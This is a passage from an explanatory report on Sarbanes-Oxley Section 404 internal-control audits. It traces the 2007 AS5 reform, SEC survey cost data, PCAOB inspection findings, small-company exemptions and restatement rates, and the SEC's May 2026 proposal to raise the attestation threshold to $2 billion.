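| 10 medium sites | $340 million | 3 visited, 120 controls | 1 visited, 24 controls |
| Currency desk | $6 million | 1 visited, 8 controls | 1 visited, 8 controls |
| 5 smallest sites | $4 million | None | None |
| Company-wide controls | | 12 controls | 12 controls |
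| Total | $1,000 million | 8 sites visited, 300 controls | 6 sites visited, 140 controls |

The auditor tests fewer than half as many controls but visits only two fewer sites. Half of the reduction in testing comes from skipping two medium sites that it had visited only to reach 75 percent, and the other half comes from relying on head office's budget comparison at the five remaining sites.

Both savings depend on the auditor's judgment. If the budget comparison could catch only errors above $20 million, the auditor would have to test the payroll and payment controls at those five sites, and the total would rise to 220. If the four large sites had supplied 80 percent of revenue, AS2 would not have led the auditor to add sites, and the gap would have been smaller. The AS5 auditor also accepts some extra risk, because it never visits nine medium sites with combined revenue of $306 million,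 compared with seven with $238 million under AS2. If a manager at an unvisited site is inventing sales, the company-wide controls have to catch it.

AS5 could reduce testing further in the second year. Suppose 30 of the 140 controls are low-risk checks that staff perform by hand every day, and that all 30 worked last year and have not changed. In AS2's examples, the auditor repeated such a daily check on 25 items, which would mean 750 items here. Under AS5, the auditor might follow one transaction through each control, or 30 in all.

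### A standard without an upper limit

The PCAOB's draft told auditors to test "only those controls that are important" to their conclusion. Commenters objected that an auditor who tested even one control that later proved unimportant would have broken the standard. The PCAOB agreed that it should not set a maximum amount of work, and removed the sentence and others like it. It also dropped a proposed requirement to assess the risk of each control separately, because auditors already assessed risk for each assertion. These changes made AS5 easier to apply, but they also let auditors go on testing as much as before without breaking any rule.

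Other critics worried that auditors would test too little. Several argued that auditors had often failed when applying a risk-based approach to the accounts, so it was unwise to rely on that approach for controls. The PCAOB answered that the early years of AS2 had shown the opposite danger, since auditors who ignored risk could overlook the areas most likely to go wrong. It thought the existing rules on risk assessment were adequate, though it had already made reviewing them a priority.

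A large majority of the 175 letters supported the general approach. The SEC received 37 more letters on the final version, and all six audit firms that wrote supported it. America's Community Bankers, a trade group for smaller banks, and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales doubted that auditors had enough incentive to change. They said the PCAOB's inspectors would have to respect auditors' judgment about where less work was enough. An auditor who expects inspectors to criticize missing tests but not unnecessary ones will keep testing, even if the standard permits less.

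The SEC promised to check whether inspections were encouraging auditors to work more efficiently. It expected costs to fall, and no one who wrote to it predicted that they would rise. But several groups, including the National Venture Capital Association, doubted that smaller companies would save much. The SEC's staff planned to study what companies paid.

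## Did the 2007 changes cut costs, and did audits get weaker?

In an SEC staff study published in September 2009, companies that needed an auditor's attestation reported costs about 19 percent lower, on average, in their first year under the new rules. Large companies got most of the saving, and some of it would probably have come anyway as everyone got used to the work. In 2012 the PCAOB reported that auditors had lacked enough evidence for 15 percent of the opinions on internal controls that its inspectors had checked. It then pressed auditors to do more work, without changing the standard.

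### The SEC's survey

The SEC (2009) asked executives what Section 404 had cost their companies before and after the 2007 reform. Staff contacted up to three officers at each of 8,215 companies that filed annual reports and had usable stock price data. The survey ran from December 4, 2008 through January 2009, and 2,907 companies, or 35 percent, responded. Earlier surveys on the subject had response rates of around 5 percent.

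Such surveys usually suffer from low response, which can bias the results because angry companies have more reason to reply. The economists tested for this bias. Nearly half of the companies with an auditor's attestation answered, and they looked much like those that did not. Among companies without attestation, the ones that answered were larger and healthier. Staff also phoned 500 randomly chosen companies to press them to take part, and these companies reported costs close to those of the volunteers. The economists could check only one answer, total audit fees, against public filings. Respondents reported slightly lower fees than those in the filings, which define the fee more broadly.

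The other costs are executives' estimates. The economists valued staff time at $121 an hour, the going rate for a junior accountant. In the table, "before" means the last fiscal year ending before November 15, 2007, when AS5 became mandatory, and "after" means the first one ending on or after that date. The "expected" column gives forecasts for the year in progress.

| Average cost, companies with auditor attestation | Before | After | Expected | Change, before to after |
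|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $1,533,000 | $1,347,000 | $1,217,000 | -12% |
| Auditor's fee for the controls work | $821,000 | $652,000 | $584,000 | -21% |
| Consultants and other vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 | -29% |
| Software, travel and other | $162,000 | $138,000 | $126,000 | -15% |
| Total | $2,866,000 | $2,330,000 | $2,030,000 | -19% |

The rows do not add up to the totals because some companies could estimate one cost and not another. A few very large companies also pull the averages up. The median company's total fell from $1.19 million to $1.04 million, or 13 percent. Average staff time had the biggest drop in dollars, but the answers varied so much that this drop could have been due to chance.

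Staff time is the largest cost here, but GAO, citing a 2013 study based on survey data, reports that auditors' fees are the largest, at almost half the total. The ranking depends partly on how staff time is priced. Financial Executives International used $50 an hour in its surveys. At that rate, the 11,131 hours that companies reported after the reform would cost about $557,000, less than the auditor's $652,000.

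### Who saved money

| Public float | Before | After | Expected | Change, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | $769,000 | $690,000 | $581,000 | -10% |
| $75 million to $700 million | $1,093,000 | $1,011,000 | $935,000 | -7% |
| Over $700 million | $5,042,000 | $3,986,000 | $3,586,000 | -21% |

Only the large companies' average fell by more than chance could easily explain. The sample of the smallest companies is also small, with 50 before the reform and 83 after, because companies of that size did not need an attestation. Most of those in the sample had volunteered for one or had shrunk since they first needed it.

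Companies that filed only management's report saw no clear saving. Their average cost fell from $425,000 to $336,000, a drop that could be due to chance, while the median rose from $111,000 to $162,000. Many of these companies were just starting to comply in the "after" year, so the comparison is a poor test of the SEC's guidance to managers.

Costs also fall as companies gain experience, and they had already fallen for two years under AS2. The SEC's economists therefore compared companies with the same amount of attestation experience, and much of the saving disappeared. Among companies with a float of $50 million to $150 million, those in their first year of attestation paid about $755,000 before the reform and $760,000 after it. Those with at least three years' experience paid $774,000 before and $785,000 after. Only those in their second year paid much less after the reform, $537,000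 compared with $1.08 million, and there were barely 40 of them in each period.

At companies with a float above $700 million and at least three years' experience, the average cost fell from $4.31 million to $3.63 million, or 16 percent. This is probably the fairest single estimate of the reform's effect on large companies, though it barely meets the loosest common threshold for statistical significance. The bigger drop among large newcomers is weaker evidence. Their first-year cost fell from $10.8 million to $4.3 million, but over the same period the cost for large companies in their second year rose from $2.8 million to $6.4 million. Many of the 68 large second-year companies after the reform were probably among the 64 high-cost newcomers before it.

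The strongest evidence that AS5 cut costs is in auditors' fees. These had barely changed in fiscal 2006 despite the 2005 guidance, but after AS5, respondents to the SEC's survey reported a 21 percent drop in the controls part of the fee. Smaller newcomers also paid their auditors less for this work, $161,000 on average compared with $228,000, though their total cost did not fall. Some of them may have done more of the work themselves, since their staff hours rose, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

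Among executives who answered an optional question, two thirds at companies with a float above $700 million and about half at smaller companies said that AS5 had reduced their total cost. Hardly any, at companies of any size, said that AS5 had raised it. About 63 percent of those who rated AS5's effect on the length of the controls audit in the first year said that it had shortened the audit, most often by a little.

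Smaller companies continued to spend more on Section 404 relative to their size. Companies with a float of $50 million to $150 million spent an average of 0.79 percent of their assets on it in their first year of attestation, and 0.59 percent from the fourth year on. Companies above $700 million spent an average of 0.14 and 0.08 percent. The economists found a roughly similar gap in audit fees unrelated to Section 404, so part of the difference comes from the general cost of being a small public company.

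### Why nobody can split the fee cleanly

The survey's figure for the cost of the auditor's controls work depends on a guess by executives, who reported their total audit fee and then estimated what share of it went to controls. The average estimate was 38 percent before the reform and 35 percent after.

The SEC's economists cite two 2009 working papers on companies that had just come under the attestation rule. In the first, Mithu Dey and Mary Sullivan estimated that the controls audit made up a median of 42 percent of these companies' total audit fees in 2006 and 37 percent in 2007. If the audit of the accounts cost the same in both years, the controls fee fell by about 19 percent, close to the survey's 21 percent. But the difference was not statistically significant, so their data are also compatible with no saving. In the second, William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson found a larger change.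 Audit fees at companies getting their first attestation rose by 91 to 114 percent in the AS2 years and by 54 percent in 2007.

Better bookkeeping would not fully solve the problem, because in an integrated audit the same test often supports both the opinion on the accounts and the opinion on controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor would charge $100,000 to audit a company's accounts alone and $140,000 for an integrated audit. The controls opinion adds $40,000, or 29 percent of the bill. But the auditor may have spent $70,000 worth of time testing controls, because good results let it skip $30,000 of direct checks on balances. By that measure, controls testing made up half the audit. A company asked for "the share due to Section 404(b)" could correctly give either figure.

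Auditors told the SEC's staff that they do not usually break down their fees for clients. Many companies get a quote for the extra work before their first attestation, and the economists suspected that some executives were still relying on that quote years later. In 2025 GAO still found no data on the cost of attestation alone, so it used total audit fees instead.

### Were the costs worth it to the executives?

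About 73 percent of respondents said that Section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48 percent said that it had made the company better at preventing and detecting fraud. However, about 87 percent saw no effect on their ability to raise capital. A third said that the rules had made operations less efficient, while a fifth said that they had made them more efficient. About 44 percent of respondents from US companies, and 70 percent of those from small companies, said that Section 404 had led their company to consider going private at least somewhat seriously.

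Executives were also more likely to see benefits from the rules at other firms than at their own. About 40 percent had more confidence in other companies' reports because of Section 404, but only 24 percent thought investors had more confidence in their own company's reports. The economists suggested that executives may not want to admit that their earlier reports deserved less trust.

An optional question asked them to rate benefits against costs on a scale from -3 (costs far outweigh benefits) to +3 (benefits far outweigh costs). It received about 1,100 answers for each year.

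| Public float | Costs larger, before | Benefits larger, before | Costs larger, expected | Benefits larger, expected | Average score, before and expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 53% | 3% | 73% | 12% | -2.0, then -1.6 |
| $75 million to $700 million | 66% | 11% | 49% | 29% | -1.3, then -0.5 |
| Over $700 million | 67% | 15% | 37% | 38% | -1.0, then -0.1 |
| All | 63% | 10% | 53% | 26% | -1.3, then -0.7 |

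The rest said the two were equal or the question did not apply. Nearly 39 percent of the smallest companies chose "not applicable" for the year before the reform, which is why the share of these companies that put costs ahead appears to rise.

Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues (2013), in *Economic effects of SOX Section 404 compliance*, analyzed the answers of 2,901 corporate insiders. They also found that most respondents saw benefits but did not think these outweighed the costs. But respondents rated compliance as more efficient with more years of experience, with an auditor's attestation, and after the company had fixed a material weakness.

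In its 2026 proposal, the SEC cites the staff study for negative net benefits and the 2013 paper for benefits that came to exceed costs. Both readings are possible because they describe different companies at different times. The average score across all respondents was negative in every year, including the forecast. Among large companies, slightly more respondents expected benefits to exceed costs in the year in progress than expected the reverse. Their average score was still just below zero because 9 percent chose the worst possible score and only 3 percent chose the best. Large companies' executives had moved from a clearly negative view to about even, while most small companies' executives still thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

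The scores may also be too negative. Some respondents skipped the optional question and answered it only after a phone call from the staff, and they were less negative than those who had answered unprompted. Small companies with an attestation were happier with Section 404 than those without one, but many had chosen to get it, so the audit itself may not explain the difference.

*SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the whole Act, concludes from survey evidence that officers and investors did not see the Act as a significant problem once regulators had relaxed Section 404(b). It also concludes that the Act may have produced net benefits, but that the research was still too weak to support any conclusion about net costs. Executives are also judging a rule whose costs they pay and whose benefits go partly to outsiders.

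### What inspectors found

The earliest evidence that audits had not got worse as they got cheaper came from the SEC's phone interviews with 30 lenders, analysts, rating agencies and other users of company accounts. Most said that the benefits they got from Section 404 had not changed much over time. But they read the auditors' opinions and could not see the work behind them.

In December 2012 the PCAOB published its first full review of how auditors were applying AS5. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*, the review covered 309 audits by eight large firms, all inspected in 2010. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls. For the 2011 inspections, some of which were not yet final, the figure was 22 percent. Jeanette Franzel, a PCAOB board member, called the numbers "just too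 high" in Financial Planning's *Accounting Board Report Highlights Audit Deficiencies*.

In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. This is likely in an integrated audit because an auditor who relies on the controls checks fewer balances directly. If the auditor has not tested those controls properly, it lacks enough evidence for either opinion.

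Another 50 audits had lesser faults, mostly failures to follow the firm's own methods, according to *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (Journal of Accountancy, 2012). In all, inspectors found some fault with the work on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) in almost a third of the audits.

Many of the faults were in areas where AS5 had given auditors more freedom. Inspectors often found too little testing of management review controls, such as a monthly comparison of actual sales and spending with the budget. Some of the 2010 audit teams had not done enough to establish whether such a comparison was precise enough to rely on. Others relied on computer reports without testing the data in them, or tested a control in the summer and did too little to confirm that it still worked at year-end. Some relied too much on other people's work.

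The PCAOB said possible causes included misuse of the top-down approach, staff cuts and the resulting workload, inadequate training, and poor communication with the firms' computer specialists. Cindy Fornelli, head of the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, accepted that performance needed to improve and said firms had spent the past year working on it.

These figures do not show that audits got weaker after 2007. The PCAOB published no comparable failure rate for the AS2 years, when its inspectors had also found gaps in the testing. The rise from 15 to 22 percent could mean worse audits or stricter inspectors. Inspectors also favor audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. The board stressed that a deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong or its controls poor. The inspections do show that many auditors had used the freedom of AS5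 without doing the thinking it called for.

### More hours under the same standard

The PCAOB responded with advice and further inspections, and left AS5 as it was. On October 24, 2013, its staff issued Practice Alert No. 11, which explained how to apply the existing standard to the problems in the 2012 report, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *PCAOB Issues Practice Alert on Internal Control Audits*. *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, gives the example of auditors who tested a control over revenue as a whole without asking whether the products sold or the terms of sale made some kinds of revenue riskier than others. The staff also encouraged audit committees to ask their auditors about inspection results and what they were doing about them, which gave the auditors' clients a reason to care about the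 inspectors' opinion.

Protiviti's *Building Value in Your SOX Compliance Program* (2013), a survey report, lists PCAOB inspections among the new challenges for companies, because the inspections were changing how outside auditors examined controls. Protiviti is a consultancy that sells help with compliance, so it had some interest in pointing out new difficulties. Its *Benchmarking SOX Costs, Hours and Controls* (2019) reports that companies' own compliance costs were trending downward, but they were spending more hours on the work, and external audit costs had risen again.

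One audit committee member told GAO that the hours the company's auditor spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member attributed the increases to the PCAOB's evolving requirements, not to the company's growth. Associations of auditors, financial executives and audit committee members gave GAO similar accounts, saying that inspectors were raising more low-level issues and wanted more documentation.

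PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspecting it had been consistent. The text had indeed not changed. Whether inspections were consistent is harder to check, but both sides could be largely right. Because AS5 leaves the amount of testing to judgment, auditors learn how much is enough partly from what inspectors criticize. After 2012, a firm that had done modest testing in good faith could read in a public report that such testing fell short, and it would sensibly do more even though no rule had changed. Some commenters on AS5 had worried about this in 2007.

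Broader data do not show a general surge in cost. Protiviti told GAO that companies' internal compliance costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, which it credited to outsourcing and offshoring. In its 2023 survey, the average was about $700,000 for companies with a single location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. GAO's sample of 98 companies showed no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023. Neither source contradicts the audit committee member. Protiviti's figures leave out the auditor's fee, and all of GAO's 98 companies had only come under the attestation rule between 2020 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to companies that auditors had been checking since 2004. New software also makes the trend harder to interpret, because auditors must test a new system in its first year even if it saves work later.

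Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox tested whether the pressure improved audits in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). They compared audit firms and years with different rates of deficient controls audits, as reported by inspectors. After inspectors reported higher rates at a firm, its auditors issued more adverse opinions on controls. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests that the auditors had become better at spotting bad controls and were not only protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, so the results support both the PCAOB's view that inspections worked and the companies' complaint that they paid for the improvement.

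### Oversight in late 2026

Inspectors see an audit only after it is finished. A firm's own quality-control system is supposed to catch problems earlier through training, staffing and internal reviews, the areas the PCAOB suspected in 2012. The board adopted a stricter standard for these systems, QC 1000, in 2024, postponed it by a year, and then loosened it before any firm had to follow it. The SEC approved the amendments on November 2, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the amended version takes effect on December 15.

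The 2007 audit standard, now called AS 2201, is still in force. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, auditors will apply the standard to far fewer companies, and inspectors will have fewer internal control audits to choose from.

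## Which companies were excused from the auditor's check, and with what result?

More than half of all companies are now exempt from auditor attestation. The exemption saves small companies a lot of money relative to their size, but its effect on the reliability of their accounts is harder to measure. A study of the newest exemption, from 2020, found no decline in the quality of reporting, while research on an older one found that it let weak controls go unreported. This research does not cover companies as large as most of those the SEC proposed to exempt in May 2026.

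### From postponement to exemption

The exemption for small companies began as a series of delays. Under the SEC's 2003 rules, companies with a public float below $75 million had to comply with both halves of Section 404 for fiscal years ending on or after April 15, 2005. The SEC postponed that date in at least seven releases between February 2004 and October 2009 because it accepted that smaller companies might have more trouble preparing the reports. The postponements after 2007 covered only the auditor's attestation.

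Congress made the delay permanent in July 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a response to the financial crisis, added Section 404(c), which exempts companies from the auditor's check if they are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers under the SEC's definitions. SEC staff said this covered about 60 percent of reporting companies at the time. According to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011), some members of Congress wanted to help larger companies too. The Act required the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million, and whether an exemption would encourage companies to list in the United States.

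The staff reported in April 2011 and advised against any new exemption. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) summarized the findings for its member firms in *SEC Study Concludes that Existing Investor Protections of SOX 404(b) for Accelerated* (2011). The staff found that investors generally valued the auditor's opinion and that accounts were more reliable when an auditor had examined the controls. They found no conclusive evidence that the requirement affected where companies chose to list. They also thought an exemption would save less than its supporters hoped, because an exempt company's auditor still has to evaluate the controls to some extent when auditing the accounts. The CAQ's member firms sell these audits and had lobbied to keep the rule, but the SEC describes the staff's advice in the same way in its 2026 proposal.

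A year later Congress created another exemption anyway, this time for newly public companies. The JOBS Act of 2012 followed a report by a task force of venture capitalists, executives, bankers and others, who wanted an easier start for companies going public. The act excused emerging growth companies from attestation for up to five years. Companies can lose this status sooner, for example by reaching the revenue limit or a float of $700 million. GAO cites a study of 40 such companies in which 17 had lost the status within two years of going public.

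The revenue test of March 2020 helped companies whose shares become valuable long before they sell much, such as biotechnology firms. The SEC reasoned that part of the cost of attestation is fixed, and that companies with little revenue could otherwise spend that money on research or hiring. It thought that investors in such companies care more about prospects than current accounts. These companies also seemed less prone to some kinds of restatement, such as those over when to record a sale. But in some of the SEC's own data, low-revenue companies that needed attestation had restated less often than those that did not need it. The SEC also considered excusing every company with a float below $250 million, but decided against it out of concern for the reliability of their accounts.

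### Why the cost weighs more on small companies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attestation costs any company $200,000 plus 20 cents per $1,000 of revenue, and that every company's profit is 5 percent of revenue.

| Revenue | Cost of attestation | Share of revenue | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $204,000 | 1.02% | 20% |
| $200 million | $240,000 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| $2 billion | $600,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
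| $20 billion | $4,200,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The largest company pays about 20 times as much as the smallest, but the cost takes a fifth of the smallest company's profit and very little of the largest's. Going from $20 million to $200 million in revenue cuts the burden by almost nine tenths, while going from $2 billion to $20 billion makes little difference. The argument for excusing companies based on size is therefore strong for very small companies but weakens quickly as revenue grows. It also leaves out the benefits of the check, which grow with size too if a control failure at a large company hurts more investors.

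Stock prices suggest the same pattern. In a 2007 paper that the SEC cites, Ivy Xiying Zhang studied how companies' market values changed when the SEC announced its early postponements. Similar companies got longer or shorter extensions depending on when their fiscal years ended. Small companies (median value $22 million) with longer extensions gained 1.3 percent more in market value than those with shorter ones. Among accelerated filers (median value $509 million), the difference was not statistically significant.

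### What companies pay when they lose the exemption

The most recent cost figures come from GAO's 2025 report. GAO identified 539 companies that first came under the attestation rule between 2020 and 2022 and had never volunteered for an attestation. It randomly selected 102 US companies from this group and found fee data for 98. Total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to look at the controls in advance. They rose by another $47,000 the year after.

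Some of this increase would have happened without Section 404(b), because companies usually lose the exemption by growing, and larger companies pay more for any audit. GAO therefore ran a regression on the 96 companies that had revenue, using five years of data for each and adjusting for revenue and year. Companies subject to attestation paid 19 percent more for their audits than exempt ones. Every company in the sample changed status, so this largely compares the same companies before and after the change.

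GAO warns that its results cannot be generalized to all public companies. Total fees are only a proxy for the cost of attestation, and they exclude staff time and consultants. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company expected that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-off. Every company in the sample was becoming subject to the attestation requirement, so a company that becomes exempt may not save the same amount, because it has already paid to set up its controls.

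Other estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things:

- Susan Chaplinsky, Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Katie Moon (2017) estimated that compliance raised audit fees by 8.8 percent, or about $100,000 a year, at companies with revenue under $1 billion.
- The SEC put the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year in 2019.
- Craig Lewis and Joshua White (2023) arrived at about $800,000, including consultants and staff, but from the answers of only four to seven biotechnology firms.

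The companies that the SEC now wants to exempt are larger than those in most of these samples. The SEC expects each of them to save more money, though the cost of the auditor's check may be a smaller burden relative to their size.

### Companies just above and just below the line

A threshold gives researchers something close to an experiment. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, but in 2004 only the second had to comply with Section 404. If companies just above and just below the line then start to differ, the rule is the likely reason, as long as companies cannot choose which side they are on.

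Peter Iliev used this approach in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), comparing small companies that had to comply with exempt companies of similar size. Those that complied paid much higher audit fees and had lower stock returns. They also reported their earnings more conservatively, but Iliev concluded that for small companies the costs outweighed the benefits. The study is good evidence about the first years of Section 404 but a poor guide to today's exemption. Until the end of 2007, companies below the line did not file management's report either, so the comparison measures the combined effect of management's report and the auditor's check. The companies above the line were also paying for audits under AS2, before the 2007 reform.

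Some companies did choose their side of the $75 million line. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman looked at companies with a reason to stay below it. These companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, and cut the number of shares in outside hands. These are side effects of the threshold itself, and fee surveys don't measure them. They also make it harder to compare companies just above and below the line, because those that work to stay small may differ from the others in other ways.

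Companies may not have kept trying to stay below the $75 million threshold. Dhammika Dharmapala (2022) looked for bunching, an unusual concentration of companies just under a threshold. The bunching below $75 million was clearer from 2003 to 2009 and had almost disappeared from 2010 to 2015. This is a little surprising, since staying small became more valuable once the exemption was permanent. Falling compliance costs may explain it. However, Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu (2024) found bunching at three public float thresholds in data from 1992 to 2018, and found that companies stayed below them mostly by borrowing instead of selling shares. The SEC concedes that if companies start to bunch below its proposed $2 billion threshold, more of them will be exempt from attestation than it has estimated.

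In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay compared the savings from the exemption with the harm. Their evidence is closer to the current rules, because by then exempt companies had to file management's report and lacked only the auditor's. To measure the savings, they followed audit fees at 238 companies that grew out of the exemption between 2007 and 2014, and found that attestation cost small companies about $73,000 a year in fees. They estimated that these savings were smaller than the harm from weak controls that exempt companies did not report or repair. The savings estimate is firmer, because fees appear in public filings, while researchers have to estimate how many exempt companies had undisclosed weaknesses.

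The best evidence on the SEC's 2020 exemption for low-revenue companies comes from a 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck, Jonathan Shipman and Robert Whited, who compared the newly exempt companies with companies that still needed an auditor's attestation. Far fewer of the exempt companies continued to get an attestation. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how often managers disclosed material weaknesses or in the quality of financial reporting.

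That result supports the SEC's 2020 decision, but it is limited evidence for a broader exemption. The companies had recently been through attestations, and controls that worked in 2020 would probably still work a few years later. Low-revenue companies also have simpler accounts than most. Lewis and White found that biotechnology companies listed under the JOBS Act restated less often than those that had gone public before it and needed attestation, which they attributed to the companies' lack of product sales and simple accounting. A manufacturer with $1 billion in sales across several countries has many more ways to get its accounts wrong.

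### Restatements at exempt and covered companies

The table shows the percentage of companies in each class that later restated a given year's accounts to correct a material error. The rates for 2014 to 2016 come from an SEC analysis that GAO reproduces, and the later rates come from the SEC's 2026 release. The accelerated and non-accelerated rows exclude emerging growth companies.

| Size class | Accounts for 2014–2016, yearly average | Accounts for 2021 | Accounts for 2022 | Accounts for 2023 |
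|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated (covered) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Accelerated (covered) | 2.7% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Non-accelerated (exempt) | 2.5% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Emerging growth (exempt) | 4.0% | 31.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |

The 2023 rates will probably rise, since companies often take years to find an error. The 2021 rate reached 31.4 percent mostly because SEC staff issued a statement that April on how special purpose acquisition companies should account for their warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. These companies are shells that raise money on the stock market to buy another business. There were a great many of them in 2021, and a large number had to correct their accounts.

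Accelerated filers, which need an auditor's attestation, have restated at similar rates to non-accelerated filers, which don't. This comparison understates the benefit of attestation, because the non-accelerated class contains many companies with little or no revenue, which tend to restate less often. Since 2020, the revenue test has put more such companies in that class. In the SEC's 2020 data, low-revenue companies subject to attestation did better than low-revenue companies that were exempt.

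Large accelerated filers restate least often, but they also have bigger accounting departments and longer experience. Emerging growth companies restate most often, but they are also young. We therefore can't tell from these differences how much the auditor's check contributes. Exempt companies also report material weaknesses far more often, probably for some of the same reasons.

Attestation can raise the number of restatements, because an auditor who tests controls may find an old error and force the company to correct it. The same error at an exempt company may never be corrected. A low restatement rate can therefore mean either clean accounts or errors that nobody has found.

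GAO also drew a random sample of 100 material restatements that companies announced in 2022 and 2023, 56 by exempt companies and 44 by covered ones. In 93 cases, management said its controls were ineffective. Among exempt companies, 41 of the 56 (73 percent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 covered companies (59 percent). With samples this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the two groups were the same. Because the sample contains only companies that restated, it cannot show whether exempt companies are more likely to restate.

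Exempt companies accounted for 62 percent of all restatements in 2023, according to figures from the data firm Audit Analytics cited by GAO. That share doesn't isolate the effect of the exemption either, because exempt companies make up about half of all companies and include the young ones that restate most.

### Why so few exempt companies volunteer

Any exempt company can still pay for an attestation. From 2005 to 2011, no more than about 7 percent did so. In 2024, under 6 percent did, according to the SEC's count of companies that ticked the relevant box on their annual reports.

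Managers know their own costs better than any regulator does, and most of them have evidently decided that the attestation is not worth the money. Their decision is evidence against a large reward from investors, because more companies would buy an auditor's opinion if it made borrowing or selling shares much cheaper. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, and another said it might not affect the rating.

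Attestation may still be valuable to others even if few companies choose it. Managers have no reason to count benefits to outsiders, such as investors' slightly greater trust in the market as a whole. Managers and shareholders can also want different things. A manager who suspects that the controls are poor has good reason not to invite an auditor to test them, so the companies that most need the check may be the least likely to ask for it.

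Most of the companies that have turned down the attestation are also small, and the cost is high relative to their revenue. The SEC suggests that larger companies might be more willing to continue, since they have already paid to set up their controls. The companies it excused in 2020 had also paid those costs, but the share getting an attestation fell sharply, so most of the evidence from that change is discouraging.

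### The proposal of May 2026

The SEC now proposes to abolish the accelerated class and require attestation only from large accelerated filers, whose threshold would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in public float. A company would enter the class only after two consecutive years at or above $2 billion, and leave it only after two consecutive years below. The SEC would calculate the float from the average share price over ten trading days, so that one unusual day could not change a company's status. A company would also have to have been filing reports for 60 months, up from 12, so even one worth $100 billion on its first day of trading would have about five years without an attestation.

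The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 percent of those that now need an auditor's attestation. Of these, 964 are now large accelerated filers and 632 are accelerated filers. Some are banks that would still need an attestation under banking rules. The 1,146 companies still covered by the SEC's requirement account for about 93.5 percent of total public float, compared with about 99 percent for the companies covered now.

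The SEC says that the $2 billion threshold restores the balance of 2005, when it created the large accelerated class. Companies with a public float above $700 million then made up about 18 percent of the total and accounted for nearly 95 percent of the float. The threshold has stayed at $700 million since, and by 2024 more than 35 percent of companies were above it. Adjusting it for inflation would give only $1.15 billion, while adjusting it for the rise in the S&P 500 would give $3.85 billion.

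This history is more relevant to filing deadlines than to attestation. The class of companies that the SEC created in 2005 had to file annual reports sooner than others, but the SEC did not change the $75 million threshold above which attestation already applied.

The SEC mainly argues that attestation is expensive for these companies relative to their size, and that lower costs may persuade more companies to go public and stay public. It notes that management would still have to assess the controls and publish the result. The auditor would still have to understand the controls, sometimes test them, and report any material weakness it came across to management and the audit committee in writing. Analysts, journalists and large investors also watch many of the newly exempt companies, which may help to keep their accounts honest.

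The SEC accepts that investors would probably lose some of the benefits of attestation under an exemption. It also admits that most of the research is old and covers smaller companies. Large accelerated filers have low restatement rates, which suggests that they need the check less, but auditors already check these companies every year. The SEC says it may therefore be underestimating the effect of an exemption.

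The SEC's totals for costs and benefits are of little help here because the SEC did not put a dollar value on less reliable accounts, which are opponents' main worry. It values the savings from the whole proposal, which would also cut many other disclosures, at about $1.9 billion a year. It puts the costs at $73,920, which covers only some extra paperwork.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but urges the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He objects that about 81 percent of the companies in the SEC's analysis would get lighter disclosure and no attestation by default. He also argues that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it permanent for any company that stays below the new threshold.

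Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the legal power to do this. Section 404(c) relies on the SEC's definitions, so the SEC can change who is exempt by changing them. In a 2010 request for comment, the SEC described the companies that Congress had just exempted as generally those with a float below $75 million. The new threshold would be almost 27 times as high. He invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The SEC can reasonably reply that Congress could have written $75 million into the law but chose to refer to the SEC's definitions instead. The SEC also used the same power in 2020, though for a much smaller change.

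The proposal is hard to reconcile with the staff's advice in 2011. The staff looked at companies with a float of $75 million to $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify losing the protection. The SEC would now excuse companies with floats up to eight times the top of that range, and the cost is a lighter burden for larger companies. New evidence could justify the change, and the study of the 2020 exemption provides some, but it concerns companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Many of the companies in the proposal are far bigger.

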